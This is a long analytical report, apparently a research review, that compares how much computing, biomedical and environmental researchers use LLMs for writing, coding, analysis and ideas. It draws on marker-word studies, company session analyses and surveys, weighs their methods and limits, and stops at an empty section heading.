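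The higher share of environmental science abstracts containing "underscore" doesn't show that environmental scientists use LLMs more than computer scientists do. The word was so rare in both fields before LLMs that its 2024 share is roughly the share of abstracts that are AI-assisted multiplied by the chance that an AI-assisted abstract contains it. That chance could easily differ between fields. An ecology abstract often ends with what the findings mean for conservation, and an LLM polishing that sentence may well write that the results "underscore the need" for something. A computer science abstract is more likely to end with a benchmark score. If 30% of abstracts in each field were AI-assisted, and the word appeared in 13% of the assisted ones in environmental science and 10% in computer science, the observed shares would be 3.9% and 3.0% despite equal AI use.

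Other words give different rankings. For "delve", the arts and humanities and business ranked highest in 2024, both at 1.67%, but few people would conclude that humanities scholars use AI the most. The full list of 12 terms that Kousha and Thelwall tracked would tend to make environmental science look high, because they found five of the terms, including "bolster" and "interplay", by searching environmental abstracts. "Underscore" came from earlier studies, so its ranking doesn't have this problem.

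A later study by Thelwall and Kousha is more useful for comparing fields. They used the full texts of 1.25 million MDPI articles, from journals in all three groups of fields, and scored each large journal by the average rise in their 80 terms between 2021 and 2025. A score of 11 points means that each term appeared, on average, in 11 more articles per hundred in 2025 than in 2021.

*Information*, an information science and computing journal, had one of the two highest scores, at 12 points. *Sustainability* scored 11, *Land* and *Electronics* scored 10, and *Remote Sensing* scored 9. *Water*, *Forests* and *Atmosphere* each scored 7. Most biomedical journals scored lower, with *Cells* and the *Journal of Clinical Medicine* at 5 and *Cancers* at 4, although *Healthcare* reached 8. Thelwall and Kousha conclude that uptake was higher in environmental science and lower in the life sciences.

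Scores vary within environmental research. *Diversity* and *Insects*, which publish a lot of ecology, scored 4, the same as *Cancers*, and *Geosciences* scored only 5. *Sustainability* scored higher, but it also publishes plenty of economics and management research, so some of its high score may have little to do with environmental science.

The ranking for abstracts is similar to the one for full texts at the top and bottom. *Information* and *Sustainability* tied for first place, and *Cancers* and *Insects* tied for last. But *Remote Sensing* ranked near the top for full texts and only in the middle for abstracts, so comparing abstracts alone would underestimate AI use by researchers who study the environment from satellites.

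The only long series of estimates for a field with "environmental" in its name comes from civil and environmental engineering. In *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, Sanger and Maurer (2026) studied 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. They adapted the method of Kobak and colleagues, comparing how many abstracts contained words from two lists, one of rare markers and one of common markers, before and after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that language models were used in 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025.

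Most of those abstracts are about things like buildings, soil and roads, so the headline figures are a weak guide to environmental science. Sanger and Maurer also used a stricter test, which counts an abstract only if it contains at least two rare and two common marker words. It flagged 11.9% of abstracts in 2024 and 18.8% in 2025, compared with 1.5% in 2022, when nearly all the flagged abstracts must have been false alarms. For 2025 they broke the journal results down by subfield:

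- Environmental journals: 17.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9% to 24.6%
- Hydrological journals: 17.2%, from 9.9% to 24.9%
- Construction journals: 34.6%, from 16.2% to 41.9%
- Geotechnical journals: 12.9%, from 8.2% to 16.4%

The environmental figure comes from only 21 flagged abstracts. The intervals are so wide that Sanger and Maurer report only one statistically significant difference, between construction and geotechnical engineering, whose intervals still overlap slightly.

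The 26.9% for civil and environmental engineering doesn't show that engineers use half as much AI as biomedical researchers, whose figure for abstracts in the same year was 53%. The first figure is a simple word gap, while Holzwarth and colleagues corrected theirs. For 2024, the corrected figure for biomedical abstracts was 31%, about 2.3 times the simple gap of 13.5%. Multiplying 26.9% by the same factor gives about 62%, which is above the biomedical figure. The difference in method could therefore easily reverse the order of the two fields, although this calculation is very rough because the two biomedical estimates come from different collections of papers and the engineers' marker words may work better or worse.

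### Does any ranking survive?

The table puts the main figures side by side. A dash means that the source gives no usable figure for that group.

| Source | Measure and period | Computing | Biomedical | Environmental | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Share of sentences in abstracts, September 2024 | 22.5% | Lower (bioRxiv) | – | Yes, across the row |
| Kobak and colleagues | Word gap in PubMed abstracts, 2024 | About 20% (computational journals) | 13.5% (all of PubMed) | – | Yes, across the row |
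| Sanger and Maurer | Word gap in civil engineering abstracts, 2024 | – | – | 15.3% | Roughly, with the row above |
| Sanger and Maurer | The same, 2025 | – | – | 26.9% | No |
| Gray | Growth in articles with marker words, 2022 to 2024 | 2.4 times | 2.1 times | – | Partly: no conference papers |
| Kousha and Thelwall | Scopus papers with "underscore", 2024 | At most about 3.5% | 1.83% (dentistry only) | 3.84% | Weakly: a single word |
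| Thelwall and Kousha | Average rise of 80 terms in MDPI full texts, 2021 to 2025 | 10 to 12 points | 4 to 8 points | 4 to 11 points | Yes, but not a share of papers |
| *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* | LLM-generated content on arXiv, 2023 to 2025 | 14.0% (reviews 21.4%) | – | – | No |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Share of open-access full papers, 2025 | – | 77% | – | No |

Computing's lead over biomedicine is the best-supported difference. It appears on preprint servers, within PubMed, in journal articles and at MDPI, and these sources have different weaknesses. Some of the lead within PubMed could be due to faster publication in computing, as Kobak and colleagues acknowledge. The word gap in civil engineering grew by 11.6 points between 2024 and 2025, or about a point a month. If biomedical gaps grew at a similar rate, a publication delay of six or seven months would account for the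 whole difference between 20% and 13.5%. Publication delays are much less of a problem when comparing arXiv with bioRxiv, so that comparison should count for more.

Only some environmental fields appear to rank above biomedical ones. In the MDPI figures, sustainability, land use and remote sensing do, but ecology appears to be level with biomedical fields. The civil engineering figure for 2024 is only 1.8 points above the PubMed one. Sanger and Maurer used 2022 as their baseline instead of projecting the earlier trend forward, which could explain a gap that small.

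He and Bu's results are consistent with environmental fields using AI most, but don't confirm it. They applied one method to 5.2 million abstracts in 5,114 leading journals, from January 2021 to June 2025, and found the largest increase in the physical sciences. Their four broad domains come from OpenAlex, which includes computer science, environmental science and earth science in the physical sciences. Computing and much of environmental research are therefore in the same group, ahead of the health and life sciences, and the results don't show how much each field contributed.

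The data don't clearly show whether computing or environmental research uses AI more for writing papers. *Information* was only one point ahead of *Sustainability*, and the word "underscore" gives the opposite order. The MDPI study comes closest to a 2026 estimate that uses one method for all three groups, but it covers only one publisher and measures the rise of particular words, not the share of papers written with AI. Converting that rise into a share would require extending the procedure that Holzwarth and colleagues developed for biomedical papers to computing and environmental papers.

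Comparing the share of papers with some LLM help in each field would be less informative now than two years ago. If 89% of biomedical papers already had some in December 2025, another field could be ahead by at most 11 percentage points, and the biomedical share has probably risen since then. Comparing passages of equal length leaves more room for differences, especially in methods sections, where only about a third of passages showed signs of LLM use. A field where researchers had used LLMs to rewrite most of the methods sections too would be using them for writing in a noticeably different way.

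## What else do scientists in each field use AI for?

Fields differ much more in how they use AI for coding than for writing. Relative to their numbers, computer scientists start about three times as many chat sessions with Anthropic's Claude as other researchers, and about eleven times as many sessions with its coding agent. Medical researchers and chemists use Claude less than their numbers would suggest. Across the sciences, scientists also use AI a lot for reading and data analysis. They use it much less for gathering data, although that takes more of their research time than anything else.

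### Computing's share of Claude sessions

Anthropic published the most detailed study comparing fields in November 2026. The study covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. Of these, 128,914 were chat sessions, including some in Cowork, a mode for office work, and 78,135 were in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study covers only individual plans, so it excludes sessions under university or company contracts. It also excludes Claude Code runs that a program started without a person taking part.

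According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, one LLM classifier identified which sessions were scientific research, and a second assigned each of them to one of SciNet's 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. The research team kept only these labels, and nobody on it read the conversations. The team then compared each field's share of sessions with its share of the world's researchers, which can't be determined from the logs alone.

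Computer scientists make up 4.3% of researchers but account for 11.9% of chat sessions and 32.7% of Claude Code sessions, or 2.8 and 7.6 times their share of researchers. The last two rows of the table come from subtraction.

| | Researchers | Chat sessions | Ratio | Claude Code sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4.3% | 11.9% | 2.8 | 32.7% | 7.6 |
| AI and machine learning only | 1.2% | 5.0% | 4.2 | 15.2% | 12.7 |
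| Rest of computer science | 3.1% | 6.9% | 2.2 | 17.5% | 5.6 |
| All other fields | 95.7% | 88.1% | 0.9 | 67.3% | 0.7 |

AI researchers are the heaviest users, but they don't account for all of computing's lead. The rest of computer science still has 5.6 times its share of Claude Code sessions.

Computer scientists also use Claude Code for a larger share of their sessions, about 62% compared with 32% for everyone else. These shares come from applying the percentages to the session counts.

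Medicine had the third-largest share of chat sessions, at 7.7%, just behind engineering at 8.4%, but this is low for such a large field. Chemistry's share was also low for its size. Fields with more researchers generally had more sessions, with a correlation across fields, on a logarithmic scale, of 0.79 for chat and 0.62 for Claude Code. Field size therefore accounts for about 62% of the variation in chat sessions (0.79 squared) but only 38% in Claude Code sessions (0.62 squared), so the use of coding agents depends more on the kind of research a field does.

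AI use varies widely within the biomedical fields, which the averages don't show. Computational biology and computational neuroscience were among the subfields that used Claude heavily for their size, so someone who analyses genomes may use AI more like a computer scientist than like a colleague who runs laboratory experiments. Environmental research probably divides in a similar way, with climate modellers and satellite specialists closer to computing than field ecologists are. This is an inference from the pattern in other fields and could be wrong.

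### Could the classifier have created the gap?

Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known labels. The classifier chose the right field for 83% of them, the right subfield for 74% and the right task for 69%. Half of the transcripts contained wording from the label, which made the task easier to guess. Excluding those transcripts lowered task accuracy to 64%.

An error rate of 17% for fields is high enough to worry about. Let s be computer science's true share of sessions, and let e be the share of other fields' sessions that the classifier wrongly gives to computer science. If the classifier recognises 83% of real computer science sessions, the observed share is:

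observed share = 0.83s + e(1 − s)

In the worst case, every mistake in the other fields is classified as computer science, so e is 0.17. With an observed share of 32.7%, s is 24%, which is still 5.5 times computer science's share of researchers. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over all the wrong fields, s is about 39%, and the published figure is too low. This kind of error therefore can't explain computing's lead in Claude Code.

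Computer science's lead in chat is less secure. It would disappear if e were about 9%, which would require roughly half of the misclassified sessions from other fields to be labelled as computer science. That seems unlikely when there are 33 possible wrong fields, but a session about a biologist's script is easier to mistake for computer science than for history. Anthropic also repeated its analysis using only the sessions with the highest classifier confidence, about 60% of the total, and its main correlations changed by no more than 0.04. This is reassuring, although high-confidence labels can still be wrong.

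A bigger problem is that scientists in some fields may be more likely to choose Claude. If programmers generally prefer it, both of computing's ratios are too high, but that can't easily explain why the Claude Code ratio is so much higher than the other. A preference for Claude Code in particular could explain the gap, so evidence from outside the company's logs is important.

### Coding in other data

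In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) gives a different ranking. Yang looked at scientists whose profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, link to an ORCID, an identifier for researchers. About 2.1% of them used Claude Code in February 2026. Economists and social scientists had the highest rates, at up to 3.4%.

The two studies may disagree because they compare different people. Nearly everyone with a GitHub profile presumably writes some code, whereas Anthropic's count of the world's researchers includes clinicians who have never written a script. Yang also counted users, so someone who opens Claude Code ten times a day counts once. Both results could be right if scientists who program adopt coding agents at fairly similar rates across fields, and computing has more of these scientists and gives them more to program. In that case, greater enthusiasm for AI among computer scientists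 would be a poor explanation for the gap.

The use of coding agents can differ widely between fields even when most of their members analyse data. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026, in which 39% of the economists used a coding agent more than once a week, compared with 25% of the political scientists and 6% of the public health researchers. Public health is the only biomedical field of the three, and its 6% is a rough figure because few respondents worked in it.

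Across disciplines, 81% of respondents had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used coding agents. Disciplines that used more AI overall also tended to use more coding agents, though they differed more in their use of agents than in their use of AI overall. Anthropic recruited respondents by offering Claude accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about AI. That could have raised all the percentages without creating the 33-point gap between economics and public health.

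Uses of AI varied less. Among AI users, 97% of those who used coding agents and 77% of those who didn't had generated code for analysing data. Editing prose was the next most common use, followed by getting advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third had used AI to draft prose. Most disciplines followed this pattern, although drafting was more common in economics and management.

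O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) recruited scientists for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* through groups for research programmers and a University of Michigan mailing list with 18,851 addresses. They analysed 868 responses from July and August 2025. Use of AI for programming varied by field and was highest among students and less experienced programmers. Most respondents preferred a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to tools made for software developers, so a study of Claude Code alone would have missed much of the AI-assisted coding scientists did in 2025.

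The survey excluded 102 people who never program for their research. That makes sense for a study of programming, but it leaves out one of the main differences between fields, which is how many researchers program. Suppose 90% of computer scientists and 30% of medical researchers program, and half of the programmers in each field use AI for it. A survey of programmers would show no difference between the fields, while a survey of all researchers would show that 45% use AI for programming in computing and 15% in medicine.

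Surveys of researchers in general indicate how common AI use is overall. O'Brien and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which 65% of academic scientists used AI in their research at least some of the time, though it had no question about programming. At one large institute in 2025, 43.2% of respondents used AI to "help write code". Older surveys are less useful for judging current use. In a 2023 survey by the journal *Nature*, for example, over 40% of researchers agreed that generative AI would make programming faster, but the question measured their expectations, not their use.

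### Data analysis and data gathering

Anthropic also sorted the research sessions into eight kinds of task and compared them with SciNet's estimates of how researchers spend their core research time, which is 36.6% of their total time. The table combines all fields, and its figures for ideas come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Task | Research time | Chat sessions | Claude Code sessions |
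|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| The other four kinds | 20.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

Data analysis and writing accounted for about two-thirds of the sessions in both products. Writing's share of chat sessions was twice its share of research time. Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task, even in Claude Code, where it accounted for 11.1% of sessions. A coding agent can edit any file on a computer, and many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system whose manuscripts look a lot like code.

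Computer scientists probably have a different mix of tasks because they prefer Claude Code. If people in every field did the same things within each product, data analysis would make up about 43% of computer science sessions and 38% of sessions in other fields. Writing would make up 23% and 27%. These differences are small, but the real ones could be larger because people in different fields probably use each product differently.

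Scientists rarely use Claude to gather data, partly because much of that work is physical. Chat logs also don't capture some of the AI that scientists use to produce data. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists in the Google survey used specialised models about as much as coding assistants.

Generating ideas and gathering data also ranked first and second for their effect on research results in Anthropic's survey of 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or find current AI weak at it. A simpler explanation for the low share of sessions about ideas is that ideas often come up during other work, and the classifier gives each session only one label. Someone who asks Claude to plot a result and then asks why one group looks odd has started forming a hypothesis, but the session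 would probably be labelled "data analysis". In a separate sample from Claude Science, Anthropic's research assistant, ideas made up 8% of sessions.

### Reading and ideas in ChatGPT

Reading features more prominently in OpenAI's study, also from November 2026, which analysed over 580,000 messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scientists worked in biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

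Claude's users seem to use AI less for reading. Even if the four unnamed kinds of task in the table were all reading, they would make up only 18.6% of chat sessions. Definitions may explain some of the difference. OpenAI counts learning together with reading, whereas Anthropic's sample includes only core research, so it might exclude a session in which a chemist learns what a mixed model is.

The two studies also average differently. Anthropic counts sessions, so heavy users have a large effect on the totals, while the OpenAI study by Liao and colleagues gives every scientist equal weight. For example, if one programmer had 90 coding sessions and 10 writing sessions, and nine other researchers each had 2 coding sessions and 8 writing sessions, coding would make up 57% of all sessions but only 27% of the average person's. Computing's heavy use of Claude Code would push Anthropic's figures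 toward coding, so OpenAI's figures are probably a better guide to what a typical scientist does with AI.

Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI report, from January 2026, in which scientists and engineers also used ChatGPT most often for writing and communication. The smallest share used it for analysis and calculations. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in Claude Code. The report covered a much larger group than the later study, with nearly 1.3 million people a week discussing advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026). However, many of them may have been students or enthusiasts, so their habits are weaker evidence about working scientists.

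In the November study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, while ideas made up 4.2% of chat sessions with Claude. Both figures can be true because OpenAI counted anyone who had sent at least three messages about ideas. The average participant sent about 320 research messages, so less than 1% of a person's messages could be enough. The 68% figure shows that most of these scientists had tried AI for ideas, but it is very weak evidence of how much they relied on it.

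In about 35% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT for help with a specific question. In another 36%, they asked it to improve an idea they already had. Only 23% asked it to propose research questions. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the study, says it is still unclear how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*).

The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Liao and colleagues found that the scientists did this more often when a request called for more scientific expertise, even within the same kind of task. They may also have checked or corrected other output without telling ChatGPT, for example by running the code, opening the cited paper or deleting a bad paragraph, which the messages wouldn't show. About 45% of the 251 participants who answered a survey said that checking or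 correcting the output took time and limited how useful it was.

The same respondents thought that, without AI, coding would take them nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. If that is even roughly right, people who write a lot of code have the most to gain from AI, which fits computing's heavy use of it. But there are good reasons to doubt the size of the estimate. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues gives this some support, because the best predictor of how productive scientists felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once, which measures how much code they got, not whether it worked.

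All 1,819 scientists had signed up for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a plan that gives academics free access to OpenAI's best models. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and decided to fill 10,000 places by lottery, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Scientists chosen by lottery should resemble the other applicants, but they may differ from those who never applied. If scientists with no use for ChatGPT are more common in ecology than in computing, the study would make the two fields look more alike than they are.

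### A wide gap in coding and a narrow one in writing

By December 2025, researchers were using LLMs to help write about 89% of open-access biomedical papers. Even if every computing paper were written with LLM help, computing's rate would be only about 1.1 times as high. The gap is much larger for Claude Code, where the rate of use per researcher in computing is about 11 times that in all other fields combined.

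These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because a share of papers can't go above 100%, while a number of sessions has no upper limit. Two computer scientists could both use an LLM on every paper even if one used it ten times as much. Comparing chat with Claude Code avoids this problem, since both are measured in sessions and the data come from the same company. In chat, where writing makes up about a third of sessions, computing's lead over other fields is only about threefold. Its lead is much larger in Claude Code, which is built for coding. In the survey of social scientists, disciplines also differed more in their use of coding agents than in their use of AI overall.

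The gap in coding may not last. Among quantitative social scientists, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). If biomedical and environmental researchers are adopting them at a similar rate, figures from early 2026 are already out of date, and Anthropic's logs from August and September may soon be too.

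Giving people a coding agent doesn't turn most of them into heavy users, though. In the same study, Anthropic gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who hadn't yet adopted a coding agent, and compared them with a control group. Afterwards, 34% of those with access used AI for cleaning data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking whether results hold up under different assumptions. These increases of 7 to 11 points are useful but small compared with the 33-point gap between economists and public health researchers. The comparison is loose, because the trial measured any use of AI for a task while the earlier survey measured weekly use of agents, but it suggests that free access alone wouldn't close the gap between fields.

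## Do tasks, data and software explain the differences?

Differences in tasks explain part of the gap between fields, and only this explanation of the three has direct evidence. Scientists use Claude heavily for work that suits an LLM and hardly at all for physical work, and computer scientists do very little physical work. But tasks probably don't account for all of computing's lead. Restrictions on patient data plausibly limit medical researchers' use of AI, though the evidence is a handful of cases. Software explains the least, because companies have built most of their scientific AI products for the life sciences, yet medicine and chemistry use Claude less than their size would suggest.

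### Scientists use AI where it works well

Anthropic's study of research sessions used a score for how well AI could in theory do each task in the SciNet catalogue. Tasks in the top fifth of scores had about twice as many chat sessions, and four times as many Claude Code sessions, as their share of research time would predict, EconoTimes reported. Scientists hardly used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks. Use rises with the score across fields as well as across tasks, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

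Within data gathering, too, scientists rarely used Claude for clinical and biochemical data, which someone has to collect in person. They may use it more for online data than the time they spend gathering that data would suggest. So the overall figure for data gathering is low more because some of the work is physical than because of the stage of research.

The heavy use of Claude in computational biology and neuroscience also fits this explanation, and *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* reports the same for computational linguistics. Computational biologists share journals, funders and ethics committees with other biologists, so if the culture of biology kept AI use down, they should be light users too. However, they also know how to program, and some of them trained in computing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of programming skill. Robotics researchers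 are also heavy users, even though they work with physical machines.

Some tasks suit an LLM partly because mistakes show up quickly. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 model was especially helpful in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where the structure is explicit and feedback is fast. A script usually runs or crashes within minutes, while an experiment on seedlings may take a season. Fast feedback also helps companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that pass a check, which is much easier to set up for code than for fieldwork. SciNet rates how well each task suits this kind of training, and Anthropic used the rating to help explain which tasks AI does well.

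### An LLM wrote and rated the tasks

These results depend on LLMs at nearly every step. Althoff had LLMs build a catalogue of tasks by describing what researchers in each subfield regularly do, in the style of O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. SciNet's developers checked the catalogue against thousands of papers and a collection of laboratory protocols. An LLM then assessed how well AI could do each task, and in another step an LLM matched each Claude session to a task. The estimates of research time come from the same catalogue.

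The biggest worry is that the capability score may not be independent of use. LLMs are trained on text that includes many discussions of using ChatGPT to edit prose and write code, so a model could rate these tasks as suitable for AI partly because people already use AI for them. Some of the link between score and use would then be circular.

The ratios also depend on the time estimates. If a group of tasks makes up 40% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of research time by the catalogue's estimate, scientists appear to use Claude for those tasks four times as much as expected. If the tasks actually take 20% of research time, the ratio is only two. An LLM that systematically underestimates how long scientists spend on data cleaning, for example, would make data cleaning look like an unusually popular use of AI.

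When Anthropic tested the classifier that labels sessions, about three in ten labels were wrong at the level of individual tasks. Random mistakes would make the published link between score and use weaker than the true one. But the mistakes may not be random. An LLM labelling a vague conversation about a spreadsheet may choose a task commonly associated with LLM use. Restricting the sample to high-confidence labels doesn't fully solve this, because the model can also assign high confidence to biased labels.

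The finding on physical work is much safer, since it is clear without an LLM's rating that a chatbot can't draw blood or dig a soil pit. AI may still be useful to someone doing those things. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists use AI for physical tasks at laboratory and field sites in *Beyond the Desk*, and point out that earlier research had looked only at work on a computer.

### How much of computing's lead can tasks explain?

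Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article on the study. If chemists never used AI for physical work but used it as much as computer scientists for everything else, they would use it 60% as much overall, and computer scientists would use it 1.7 times as much as chemists (1 / 0.6). The actual gap is much larger, about threefold for chat and elevenfold for Claude Code.

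Physical work alone therefore can't explain computing's lead. The rest could come from differences in desk work, since a coding agent is better suited to writing a program than to filling in an ethics application. As a rough estimate, if computer scientists spent all their research time on tasks in the top fifth by capability score, and used Claude for them at the average rate, they would have about four times their share of Claude Code sessions and twice their share of chat sessions. They actually have 7.6 times their share of Claude Code sessions and 2.8 times their share of chat sessions.

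This isn't a strict limit. Some tasks within the top fifth probably get much more than four times the expected use, and computer scientists may do more of those. They may also spend more of their week on research than medical researchers do, in which case comparing use per researcher exaggerates their lead. But computer scientists account for about a third of all Claude Code sessions. If they use AI a lot for some other reason, such as knowing the tools well, that would raise the figures for the tasks they do.

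A better test would compare the same task across fields, such as how often ecologists and computer scientists use AI per hour of debugging. If the rates were similar, tasks would explain nearly all of the gap between fields. Without that comparison, it seems reasonable to conclude that tasks explain a large part of the gap and that something else adds to it.

Anthropic's estimates of future benefits differ between fields for the same reason. In its economic model, widespread use of current AI would multiply research output by 1.96 in computing, 2.02 in statistics and 1.41 in chemistry. If AI could do everything except physical work, some computational fields would produce 15 to 16 times as much, compared with three to four times in laboratory sciences. These gains are calculated from assumptions about costs and tasks, including the LLM's ratings, and have not been observed, so they are weaker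 evidence than the session counts.

### Public, private and scattered data

Computing researchers publish a lot of material that an AI system can use directly. For example, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a way to turn published papers into exercises for AI agents automatically. An LLM finds each graph of results in a paper, draws a box around it and removes it from the file. The agent then gets the rest of the paper, internet access, an hour and a share of one graphics chip, and must rerun the experiment and recreate the missing graph. It can run a smaller version if the original experiment was too large.

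The procedure produced 242 training tasks and 68 test tasks from 100 well-known papers. All the training tasks came from machine-learning papers, while the test tasks came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The procedure can easily produce more tasks because a computer can repeat a machine-learning experiment, but not a clinical trial or ten years of bird counts. Over time, this could make AI agents better at computing research than at most other research. But this example is about training agents, so it doesn't show that computer scientists use LLMs more because their data are public.

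Biomedical researchers also have plenty of public data, including shared databases of protein structures and gene activity, but privacy law makes patient records harder to use. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a program that runs on the laboratory's own computers, so a sensitive dataset can stay where it is and Claude receives only the context it needs for each step of the analysis. This helps, but a hospital still has to decide whether that context may be sent outside, particularly if it could include details from individual records.

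One biomedical example in the announcement is Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies how inherited genetic variants affect the risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. Francis reported completing analyses in roughly a tenth of the usual time, and the group checked the results independently. Inherited DNA is among the most sensitive research data, so sensitive subject matter doesn't rule out using an LLM. However, Anthropic gives no details of what the model received, and a company's launch announcement features successes, so it wouldn't include a hospital that had refused to use an LLM.

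In medicine, the effect of privacy on Claude use is also hard to separate from the effect of tasks. Medical researchers spend a lot of time with patients, which would keep their Claude use low even if every record were public. A fairer test would compare researchers who do similar analyses, some with open data and others with restricted data.

In environmental research, inconsistent data are usually a bigger problem than privacy. Many satellite images, river measurements and species records are free to download, but they come from different instruments and observers, and the notes needed to combine them may be missing. An LLM can write code to join two tables, but it can't supply those notes.

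An LLM can be very useful to ecologists when the data are already in good order. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case involving neutral theory, which treats tree species as interchangeable to test whether chance births, deaths and migration could produce the mix of species in a real forest. In 2005, Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing this against actual tree counts, but it required too much computation to use at scale. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, later worked with Claude on a toolkit for exact calculations in physics. He asked Claude to look for uses outside physics, and the search led to Etienne's equation. They applied it to a tree census from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, and the result indicated that the mix of species was changing 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

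A single census is much easier to use than records pooled from dozens of field projects, so this was a favourable case. Claude was also looking for problems that suited the toolkit, which is different from helping an ecologist with a question they already have. According to the summary of *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), many of the links to other fields were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, and Schwartz had to work with experts to find questions that mattered in those fields.

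These cases show that data can help or hinder particular projects, but not how much of the difference between fields comes from data. Data is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

### Most scientific AI products are for the life sciences

Anthropic's Claude Science comes with over 60 ready-made skills (instructions for particular jobs) and connectors (links to outside databases and tools) for genomics, protein research, chemistry and related areas. A biologist can ask a question in plain language, and agents search several databases, each with its own format and query language. Claude Science also connects to specialised biological models such as Evo 2. Google's Science Skills, another life-science product, offers over 30 databases and tools. OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a model for qualified organisations working in areas such as genomics and drug discovery.

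Earth and environmental scientists have less of this ready-made support. iChatBio can search biodiversity collections, a much narrower task. Claude Science users can add their own connectors, so a hydrologist could link it to a river database, but someone has to set up the connector. Anthropic also offered up to 50 research projects credits worth as much as $30,000 each, with an early focus on biology and biomedicine.

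Environmental researchers have plenty of ordinary open-source software. Ecosyste.ms' *Scientific Fields*, an automatic catalogue, lists 264 projects under earth and environmental sciences, 100 under biology and 40 under medicine. The sorting is unreliable, with an average confidence of 48% for the environmental group, and the number of projects is a poor measure of their quality. Still, a coding agent can install an open-source climate package and write a script for it without a special connector, so the lack of a commercial product matters less to someone who can already program.

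Even in biology, database connectors may matter less than the general model. In AIPOCH's *Claude Science Review*, Claude Science reproduced 14 figures from a breast cancer paper without calling any of its connectors. It used only two skills, one for reading the paper and one for styling figures. This is weak evidence because AIPOCH sells a competing product and tested a single paper, but it is consistent with the wide use of general chatbots in science.

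Specialist products also can't explain the older differences, because computer scientists were already ahead in AI-assisted writing in 2024 and Claude Science came out in June 2026. If these products were the main cause, biomedical researchers should have been catching up quickly by August and September 2026, when Anthropic collected its sessions, but medicine still had a low share for its size. This comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic's main sample excluded Claude Science sessions, which would raise the biomedical figures by an unknown amount.

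Better software may instead change how much work scientists hand over at once. Radar Digital reports that AI worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of biology and biomedical sessions in Claude Science, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. Some of this difference must come from who chooses Claude Science, since someone with a long genomics analysis has more reason to install it than someone who wants an email corrected. But its tools probably also have an effect, because they let an agent move from a database search to an analysis without a person copying files between programs.

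### Chatbots and specialised models do different jobs

Low chatbot use doesn't necessarily mean that a field uses little AI. The Google study by Codreanu and colleagues, published in September 2026, drew its chatbot data from about 15 million Gemini interactions by all kinds of users. To find the scientific ones, the researchers removed personal and educational conversations, kept those from occupations where research is common, and then used another classifier to identify the ones about science.

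Research has found that scientists account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, and that they rarely use it for the same tasks as specialised models. For example, a climate scientist might use a weather model to produce a forecast and Gemini to write the script that plots it. A biologist might divide work between a protein model and Gemini in the same way.

Codreanu and colleagues call the two kinds of tool complements, which in economics means that having one makes the other more valuable. The small overlap is good evidence that specialised models aren't replacing chatbots, but weaker evidence that they increase chatbot use, because two tools can do different jobs without affecting each other. Stronger evidence would be a rise in scientists' use of LLMs after a good specialised model appeared in their field.

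The study also gives some independent support to the task-based explanation. Scientists in its survey reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research, and that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. If analysis gets faster and experiments don't, untested ideas pile up, which should affect a chemistry laboratory much more than a computer science department. The seven hours is a rough figure because these findings are self-reported.

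### An early start with machine learning

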